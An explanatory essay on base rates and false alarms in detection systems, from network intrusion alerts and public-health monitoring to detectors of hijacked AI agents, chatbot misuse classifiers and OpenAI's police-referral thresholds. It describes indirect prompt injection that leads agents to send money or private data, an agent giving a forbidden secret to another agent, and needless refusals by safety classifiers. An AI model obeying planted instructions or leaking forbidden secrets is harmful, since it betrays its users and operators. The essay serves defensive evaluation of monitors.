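A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches a rule but has a legitimate explanation. Security firms hired to probe the network for weaknesses set off 2.7 million of them. The PPV is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true positives, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too.

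The 1,114 true alerts, 0.01% of the total, average about two a day, but they all came from three attacks, one of which produced 1,101. In that attack, in November 2021, an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password. No alert sounded until the server began scanning other computers, and then they came in large numbers. The other two attacks produced 12 alerts and one. Without the database attack, the share of true alerts would have been about one in a million.

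The network alerts also missed four of the 11 known successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, which users or other sources reported instead. The true hit rate would be below seven in 11 if any other attacks went undiscovered. The center runs an unusually open network for researchers around the world, so a company's figures could be quite different.

Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Spending one minute on each would take 229 hours a day. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules cause much more work if they don't limit repeat alerts or distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. But combining alerts can discard useful details. In Illinois, a single summary alert for a scan of 200 computers didn't identify the computers.

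### Letting AI investigate the alerts

Language models can now do some of the work of checking alerts. In *CORTEX* (2025), one AI agent chooses how to investigate an alert, others search the logs, and another weighs the evidence and decides. This system produced substantially fewer false positives than a single agent. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models two sets of alerts to classify. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognized 52 of 55 real attacks and dismissed all 80 false alerts.

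Those are excellent results, but 41% of the test alerts were real attacks. A perfect score on 80 false alerts is consistent with an error rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the Illinois team would still get about 500 false alerts a day. For half the alerts it passed on to come from successful attacks, a model that caught every such attack could pass on only about 1 false alert in 13,000. Newer models may be that good, but showing it would require a model to make no mistakes on about 39,000 false alerts.

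Roelofs (2024) reports a larger result from a company with more than 50,000 employees. A model that combined weak signals from many alerts identified all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. Such evidence from real workplaces is scarce, and Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of the 87 main studies in their survey had any. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a more realistic test, in which an AI agent starts from one alert and has to search a working log system for evidence. ("SOC" here means security operations center.)

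### Five million data points a day

Yang and colleagues also noticed that the computers involved in the three attacks had rare combinations of alerts. A team could therefore rank computers by how rare their alert combinations are and investigate the rarest first. Three attacks are too few to show how well this would work, but a public-health group has used ranking in practice.

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, checks up to 5 million data points a day on cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Its reviewers look for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group first tried alerts for readings too many standard deviations from their recent average. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, so the reviewers went back to browsing charts by hand and missed important events,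 especially in smaller regions.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether a low alert count meant a calm day or a badly tuned threshold. If the readings follow a bell curve, a threshold of 4 standard deviations gives about 160 alerts per 5 million harmless readings. If the readings become 20% more scattered and nobody updates the threshold, that rises to about 2,100. Reviewers who see only the count can't know whether disease or reporting has changed. If the threshold is too high instead, there are few alerts, and reviewers may be wrongly reassured.

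The replacement scores every data point by how far it departs from what the reviewers expect, and the scores are comparable across places and diseases. Reviewers work down a ranked list and stop when the items no longer seem worth their time. They can see each item beside data from related regions, and record whether it is a real event and how serious it is.

Joshi and colleagues preregistered their evaluation plan and tested the system during three months of ordinary work. They added filters, then maps and summaries of where scores were high, and then a display of how scores had changed as the data were revised. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events per session, compared with one or two before. They recorded events 54 times as fast as with the old system and about five times as fast as with a bare ranked list.

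The figure of 54 compares the new system with manual browsing, which reviewers had turned to after abandoning the threshold alerts, although the paper's abstract presents it as a comparison between ranking and threshold alerts. The new interface clearly contributed as well, since a bare ranked list was much slower. Only three reviewers took part, and they used the versions one after another, so practice may explain some of the gain. Nobody measured how many events they missed.

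### Why a ranked list always has a top

Suppose a team has time to check three items a day. The table compares a threshold of 5 with a ranked list on three days.

| Day | Six highest scores | Alerts above 5 | Items the ranking puts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.9, 6.2, 5.8 | 6 | 9.1, 8.4, 7.7 |
| Calm | 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 2.7, 2.6, 2.6 | 0 | 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 |
| Calm, but noisier reporting doubles every score | 6.0, 5.8, 5.6, 5.4, 5.2, 5.2 | 6 | 6.0, 5.8, 5.6 |

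During the outbreak, a team that picked three of the six alerts at random would see, on average, only half of the three most extreme items. The ranking puts all three first. It also keeps the workload at three when reporting becomes noisier, because doubling every score doesn't change the order. In effect, the threshold moves each day to match the time available. (If only one state's reporting became noisier, its data would rise to the top and push other places down the list.)

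But the ranking also gives the team three items on the calm day, when none needs attention. A reviewer could dismiss a score of 3.0 as too low, but that is a threshold again, and on the noisy day a score of 6.0 would be just as misleading as an alert. Delphi leaves this decision to reviewers, who can look at the data and stop when they choose.

That works for a list that somebody reads every day, but it doesn't settle whether to wake someone at night. In the Illinois database attack, the first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, and an analyst cut off the server at 7:11. A system that is supposed to call an analyst at that hour, but not on other nights, still needs a threshold.

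## Detectors of hijacked AI agents

Attackers can also target AI agents, including those that investigate network alerts. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, files and a web browser. The agent reads the text each tool returns, which may include instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file. If the agent follows them instead of its user's request, it may send the attacker money or private data. Security researchers call the planted text an indirect prompt injection and describe an agent that acts on it as hijacked.

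A detector can examine what the agent reads or what it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does both in its agent's "auto mode", where most actions run without the user's approval. A probe scans the text that tools return, and a classifier checks each action before it runs. Successful hijacks are probably rare, so these detectors have the same base-rate problem that Axelsson described for computer networks.

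### Twelve false alerts for each true one

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) measured how well detectors would do if attacks were rare. It found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in eleven earlier evaluations, and that none of those evaluations varied that share.

Their main data came from *AgentDrift* (2026), a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in which agents handle email, banking, web, coding or medical tasks. Planted instructions hijack the agent in 5,536 sessions. Another 4,000 are ordinary, 1,500 are harmless but resemble attacks, and in the last 1,500 the agent resists the planted instructions.

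Each detector scored each session once, after the session had finished. For the detectors they trained, Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold so that 80% of the attacks in the training data scored at or above it. They also tested Meta's AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to check whether each action pursues a goal that the user didn't set, and which has its own rule for raising an alert. The test used 831 new attacks and 825 harmless sessions, of which 225 were look-alikes.

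| What the detector uses | Area under the ROC curve | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV if 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as session length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and how often the agent used each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 24% |
| The agent's actions, judged by AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
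| Every word in the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | At least 77% |

Bayes' rule gives the PPV for the detector that counts tools. At a 2% attack rate, 1,000 sessions include 20 attacks, and the detector flags 0.771 × 20, or 15.4, of them. It also flags 0.192 × 980, or 188, of the harmless sessions. The PPV is therefore 15.4/(15.4 + 188), or 7.6%, with about 12 false alerts for each true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the PPV falls to 0.4%, with about 250 false alerts for each true one. In the test, where half the sessions were attacks, 80% of the alerts were true.

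Reviewing 250 sessions to find one hijack may be worthwhile if each review takes a minute and a hijack can empty a bank account. But these detectors work after the fact, so a hit alerts someone to the hijack but doesn't prevent it.

The detector that reads every word does well on AgentDrift mostly because it learned how the data was generated. For example, "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and only 5% of the attacks. Abbasi and colleagues then tested the trained detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tools and attacks. The areas under the curve fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, and the word-based detector raised no alerts.

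AlignmentCheck, which wasn't trained on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, with an area under the curve of 0.93. But at a 2% attack rate, its PPV would be only about 10% with Llama 3.3. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift.

### Which harmless sessions are in the test?

The detector that counts tools flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the look-alikes. Its PPV at a 2% attack rate therefore depends on which of them the test includes:

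| Harmless sessions in the test | False-alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% look-alikes | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Look-alikes only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Replacing look-alikes with ordinary sessions triples the PPV, about as much as raising the attack rate from 2% to 6% would. Like the mix of early and advanced disease in Metz's example, the mix of harmless cases changes the ROC curve, so a PPV means little unless the researchers describe that mix.

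A look-alike that triggers one detector may not trigger another. A simple baseline in *AgentDrift* caught only 55% of attacks, but it flagged look-alikes (11.6%) only slightly more often than ordinary sessions (10.5%). The baseline relies partly on whether a session sends anything to an outside recipient, and most of these look-alikes don't.

Sessions in which the agent resisted an attack are harder to classify. The detector that counts tools flagged 22% of them. A team looking for hijacked agents would count those alerts as false alarms, but they might be useful to a team that wants to find and remove planted text. Failed attacks on the Illinois network raised the same question of whether such alerts are false.

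Detectors that scan what an agent reads also have to distinguish injected instructions from harmless text that resembles them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives the example of a message asking someone to bring a laptop to a meeting. This instruction is meant for a person, and real files and emails contain many like it.

Even text without instructions can cause false alarms. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on 339 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message containing only a notice that a password had been updated. The detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to 79%, and tests on ordinary text did not predict them well. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 4% of a sample of emails, web pages and software documentation, but 30% of the tool outputs.

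### When the threshold misses its target

Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold to catch 80% of attacks, but the detector based on the order of the tools caught only 68% of new attacks. A likely reason is that a trained model gives higher scores to the attacks it was trained on, so a threshold based on those scores is too high for new ones.

The strict threshold also gives a higher PPV than the intended setting would. In the simple bell-curve model, lowering the threshold until the detector caught 80% of attacks would double its false-alarm rate to about 9%. At a 2% attack rate, the PPV would fall from 24% to 15%.

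New tools can have a much larger effect. Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on four of the five kinds of task and tested them on the fifth, where every tool was new. The false-alarm rate of the detector that counts tools rose from 12–32%, depending on the task, to 50–72%. A company that gives its agents new tools should recheck the threshold on its own sessions.

### Twenty-three chances to be wrong

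A detector that checks an agent during a task gets many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, 23% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm with 5 checks, 40% with 10, and 64% with 20. Real checks are rarely independent, because an unusual but harmless task may trigger several alerts. Without independence, the share for 10 checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

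In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured the effect in a different kind of attack. Two agents share a workspace, and the first spends up to 20 rounds asking the second for a secret that the second agent's operator has forbidden it to share. The second agent sometimes gives in. Before each of its replies or tool calls, a probe reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the secret is about to leak.

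Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in sessions where nobody asked for the secret. In new sessions with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of the calls in the 51 sessions where the agent never gave in.

Those 51 sessions had a median of 23 calls. With independent errors at 5% per call, the formula predicts at least one false alarm in 69% of sessions of that length. The actual figure was 59%, because the 77 false flags were clustered in 30 sessions. A system that stopped the agent at the first flag would still have interrupted most of the harmless sessions.

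False alarms stop fewer tasks when each task has fewer checks, but they can still stop many. The AgentDojo tasks in Liu's test had three or four tool outputs on average. A detector that flagged 3.5% of harmless outputs would have stopped 12% of the tasks, and PIGuard, which flagged 30%, would have stopped 60%. Frequent interruptions are not inevitable, though. Two detectors flagged nothing in any of the 97 tasks, and one of them, from Horizon-Labs, also caught 82% of the planted instructions at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

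### Setting a threshold for the whole task

To limit false alarms per task, a designer can run the detector on a set of harmless tasks, record the highest score in each one, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of those scores exceed. This method counts each task once, so the designer doesn't need to know how strongly flags cluster within a task.

Raghav compared the two kinds of threshold on the same sessions.

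| | 5% of harmless calls | About 5% of harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without a leak that had a false alarm | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Calls flagged in those sessions | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) |
| Leaking sessions flagged by the time of the first leak | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |

The stricter threshold prevents nearly all the interruptions but misses about three-quarters of the leaks. If an alert only sends one call to a reviewer, the looser threshold may be the better choice. Raghav suggests using the looser threshold for reviews and the stricter one for stopping the agent.

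The results for the stricter threshold are somewhat optimistic because Raghav chose it on the test sessions. A threshold chosen on the probe's training sessions flagged 29% of the harmless test sessions instead of about 5%. The designer therefore needs harmless tasks that the probe was not trained on.

Gao calculates that limiting false alarms to 5% of harmless tasks requires a sample of at least 59 independent harmless tasks. Setting the threshold at the highest score in the sample gives 95% confidence that no more than 5% of similar tasks will exceed it. If more than 5% of harmless tasks would exceed a threshold, the chance that none of 59 did so would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. A 1% limit requires 299 tasks, and extra calls from the same tasks don't count toward either total.

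The guarantee holds only if future tasks resemble those 59. In one of Gao's tests on AgentDojo, where each case combined ten attempts at the same task, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 19% to 20%, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. With the limit set at 5%, a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases with a successful attack.

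### How many agents are really hijacked?

Abbasi and colleagues tested attack rates from 1% to 10%, and their sample was too small to go lower. Their 2% rate is not an estimate of how often hijacks occur, and nobody seems to have a reliable count of successful attacks in ordinary use.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of planted instructions and checked the matches. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials about the problem. Site operators had placed 81% of the confirmed instructions on their own sites, often to protect their content or identify AI visitors. In tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%.

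If an agent read 20 random pages per session and followed 8% of the planted instructions it found, it would follow one in about 1 session in 78,000, and many of those instructions would be harmless pranks. But agents don't read pages at random, and the search could not cover private email or company files, where an attacker might target a particular agent. The search also missed any instruction with unusual wording.

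Google searched the same web archive and reported in April 2026 that malicious cases had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no total, so the increase doesn't reveal the base rate. It also found that most matches from a simple search were harmless.

Without a reliable base rate, we can only calculate the PPV over a range of plausible base rates. The table includes a hypothetical detector that is much better than the two real ones.

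| Sessions with a hijack | Counts tools: 77.1% hits, 19.2% false alarms | Reads tool order: 68.2% hits, 4.5% false alarms | Invented: 80% hits, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 7.6% | 24% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.004% | 0.015% | 0.8% |

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows the same decline for a prompt injection detector. The detector's PPV is 89% when 1 input in 10 contains an injection, 43% at 1 in 100 and 7% at 1 in 1,000.

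Developers can measure false alarms on real traffic more easily than they can count attacks. In Anthropic's own tests, the action classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real cases. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had been overeager rather than hijacked. If it caught hijacks at the same rate, its PPV would be about 17% when 1 action in 1,000 was dangerous, and about 0.2% when 1 in 100,000 was.

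A company could narrow the range by reviewing every alert from its own agents. Suppose it runs the detector that reads tool order on 100,000 sessions, reviews the roughly 4,500 alerts, and finds no hijack. If the detector catches 68% of hijacks, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 session in 22,000 was hijacked. But the 68% was measured on AgentDrift, and on AgentDojo the same detector did no better than guessing, so the company couldn't tell whether its agents were safe or the detector was missing attacks.

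## Screening chatbot conversations for rare dangerous use

AI companies also screen chatbot conversations for signs of danger. A few users ask for help with a chemical weapon, describe a plan to attack someone, or write that they want to kill themselves. Software has to find those conversations among an enormous number of ordinary ones. OpenAI alone has hundreds of millions of users.

Suppose a company screens a million conversations, ten of which are dangerous. Its detector catches all ten, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about 1% of the flags are correct. Even catching nine of the ten at that false-alarm rate would require a d′ of about 4.4.

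The figure of ten dangerous conversations is an assumption, since companies don't know the true number. Many of the false flags would be harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones, such as a novelist researching a poisoning scene or a nurse asking about lethal doses. If the company handled 100 million conversations a day, it would get about 100,000 false flags daily. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 1,000 people working full time.

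### A cheap check, then a strict one

Companies can reduce cost and false flags by screening in two stages. They run an inexpensive, sensitive check on every conversation, which passes a small share to a slower, stricter check. The system flags a conversation only if both checks do.

Suppose the first check catches 98% of dangerous conversations and flags 5% of harmless ones, while the second catches 95% and flags 1%. If they err independently, the combined rates are:

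hit rate = 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

In the million conversations, the first check sends about 50,000 harmless ones to the second, which flags 500 of them along with about nine of the ten dangerous ones. The checks have d′ values of 3.7 and 4.0, but together they perform as well as a single detector with a d′ of 4.8. If the second check uses 100 times as much compute as the first, the pair uses on average 6 times the first check's compute per conversation, compared with 100 times for running the second check on everything.

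The first check needs a low threshold because the second can't recover a conversation it never sees.

This arithmetic holds only if the two checks err independently, which is unlikely when they check the same text. The novelist's poisoning scene may trigger both for the same reason. In the table, each check's false-alarm rate stays fixed, and only the overlap between their false alarms changes.

| Share of the 50,000 harmless conversations that the second check flags | False flags | Combined false-alarm rate | PPV |
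|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 500 | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.19% |
| 20% (complete overlap) | 10,000 | 1% | 0.09% |

If the two checks' false alarms overlap completely, every harmless conversation that would trigger the second check also triggers the first. The first check then saves money but removes none of the second check's false alarms. A designer therefore needs to measure the second check's false-alarm rate on the conversations the first check flags, because the rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower.

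If the second check would have missed everything the first one misses, the combined hit rate is 95%, slightly higher than if their errors were independent.

### What Anthropic's classifiers refuse, and what they cost

Anthropic has published figures for this kind of screening on real traffic. Its constitutional classifiers are designed to detect conversations about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". When a classifier flags an exchange, the chatbot refuses to answer or stops partway through.

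*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested an early version of its classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Anthropic's chatbot. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot computes anyway while it writes. For one open model, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

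The probe scores the reply continuously, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. During training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word is less likely to trigger a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month ending on 1 January 2026, in a "shadow" test that did not affect the replies users received. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. At these rates, out of a million queries, about 55,000 would reach the second stage and 500 would be refused.

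They compared four designs:

| System | Running cost relative to the previous system | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads everything | 150% | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The third design shows why the first check has to be very cheap to run. Its smaller classifier was about a third of the size of the larger one, but it accounted for 77% of the cost because it read all the traffic, while the larger one read only about 10%. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe made the first stage almost free and left the second stage with less to read. If the previous system added about 24% to the cost of running the chatbot, as in the 2025 test, the new one adds less than 1%.

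Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which exaggerates the improvement. Their version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 2025 figure is also a share of conversations, each of which can contain many queries, while the new figure is a share of queries. The third design refused slightly less often than the final one, but the final one needed much less compute and missed fewer dangerous exchanges in Anthropic's tests.

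These tests also support the point about overlapping errors. The larger classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. At the same refusal rate, pairing the larger classifier with the probe caught more dangerous exchanges than pairing it with the smaller classifier, and cost less to run.

A refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as false alarms. But if 1 query in a million is dangerous and the chatbot refuses 1 in 2,000, at most 1 refusal in 500 is correct. So many false alarms may be acceptable when the only consequence is that somebody doesn't get an answer.

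### Four actions, four thresholds

Besides refusing to answer, a company can have an employee read the conversation, ban the user or call the police. These actions do very different amounts of harm when the user is harmless, so under the cost rule from the first section, each needs its own threshold, even if they are all based on the same score.

The table uses invented costs, in units of one needlessly blocked reply.

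| Action | Harm if the user is harmless | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Act if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Have someone read the conversation | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Ban the account | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| Call the police | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20% |

At a probability of 2%, the company should block the reply and have someone read the conversation, but it shouldn't ban the user.

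The threshold for calling the police is the hardest to set. If a call were only a tenth as effective at preventing harm, the threshold would rise from 20% to 71%. If a call prevented as much harm as blocking a million replies, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. So people who agree about how bad an attack would be can still disagree about when to call the police if they disagree about how much harm a call would prevent.

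OpenAI follows a similar sequence but gathers more evidence at each step. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags an account or conversation and trained staff review it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

In October 2026 OpenAI announced milder steps as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

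Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to steer suicidal users towards help, but sends threats against others to human reviewers, who can involve the police. OpenAI may also notify a teenager's parents if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

Those alerts may miss many cases. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that no alert arrived when its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. If those accounts were independent tests, the hit rate for such conversations is probably below about 21%. But testers may not write like teenagers in distress, and OpenAI says that patterns over time, which new accounts may not show, help it recognize risk.

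### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that software had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a police referral. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required. The case was therefore a hit at the ban threshold and a miss at the referral threshold.

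The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered it today. Under the looser criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral. O'Leary dates the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months" before the letter of 26 February, which places it before the shooting, though news coverage can give the impression that the change came afterward. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to strengthen the criteria further, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated detectors.

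OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticized the company's April statement on community safety for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

The main dispute is how clear the danger was in June 2025. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge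 School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes Guardian coverage. It also asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the Canadian police, could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

Outsiders can't easily check either side's view. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give it the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). After media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

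### One known miss

Suppose reviewers investigate 20,000 accounts for possible violence, and 20 of the users are planning an attack. The reviewers can tell planners from harmless users with a d′ of 2. The table shows three thresholds for calling the police.

| Threshold | Planners reported | Planners missed | Harmless people reported | Extra harmless people reported per extra planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
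| Strict | 3 | 17 | 27 | 8.5 |
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 455 | 63 |
| Loose | 17 | 3 | 3,170 | 398 |

Every threshold misses some dangerous users, so one attack by a user OpenAI chose not to report doesn't show which threshold it should have used. The right threshold depends on how many harmless accounts looked just as alarming. OpenAI should clearly have called the police if the Tumbler Ridge account was one of five like it, but the decision is much harder if it was one of 50,000. Simulations of the Potomac collision had the same limitation because they tested lower cut-offs only on the encounter that ended in the collision.

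If some of the reviewers wanted to call the police, the account probably stood out from most of those they saw. But hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Public pressure is also lopsided, because a missed attack becomes international news and the public usually doesn't hear about a needless police visit.

The best argument for a lower threshold is that an attack can kill many people, while most police visits do limited harm. Police may also know things that the company doesn't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before. A referral is then the first stage of a two-stage check, and the police carry out the second. If they can check each referral carefully, a low PPV is tolerable, as it is for bedside alarms.

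However, this second check is much harsher than a nurse looking at a patient, because it can frighten a harmless person or lead to an arrest. Many false referrals could also make the police take later ones less seriously.

Fear of being reported to the police may also stop people from seeking help. ChatGPT can direct someone in distress to a crisis line only if that person mentions the distress. If a million users a year wrote about violent or suicidal thoughts and 1% stopped because they feared a report, 10,000 people would lose the chance to be directed to help. Nobody seems to have measured how many people actually stop. People who are planning an attack may also become more guarded, so a lower threshold could catch fewer of them than the table indicates.

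OpenAI's looser criteria seem reasonable for cases that already alarm trained reviewers, because their judgment adds information that an automated score lacks. Reporting every account banned for violence would be much harder to justify without knowing how many of those users were harmless.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. If ChatGPT has 500 million users, that is roughly one referral per 2.5 million users in three months. This very low rate doesn't show whether the threshold is too high, because we don't know how many users were planning violence. The PPV is also unknown.

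OpenAI reports far more cases of suspected child exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. The two totals aren't a fair measure of which danger is more common, because software can match an uploaded image against a list of known illegal images, and a match is much stronger evidence than an angry message.

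OpenAI says its police referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news reports of two cases. In one, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

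The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put a harmless man in jail for almost eight weeks. As with pilots who obey a collision alert, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A court can decide whether the farmer committed a crime, but its verdict wouldn't establish whether he would have carried out an attack.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't said which figures it will include. To judge the threshold for reporting accounts to the police, readers would need to know how many accounts staff reviewed, how many they reported, what the police found, and how many later attackers had been reviewed but not reported.
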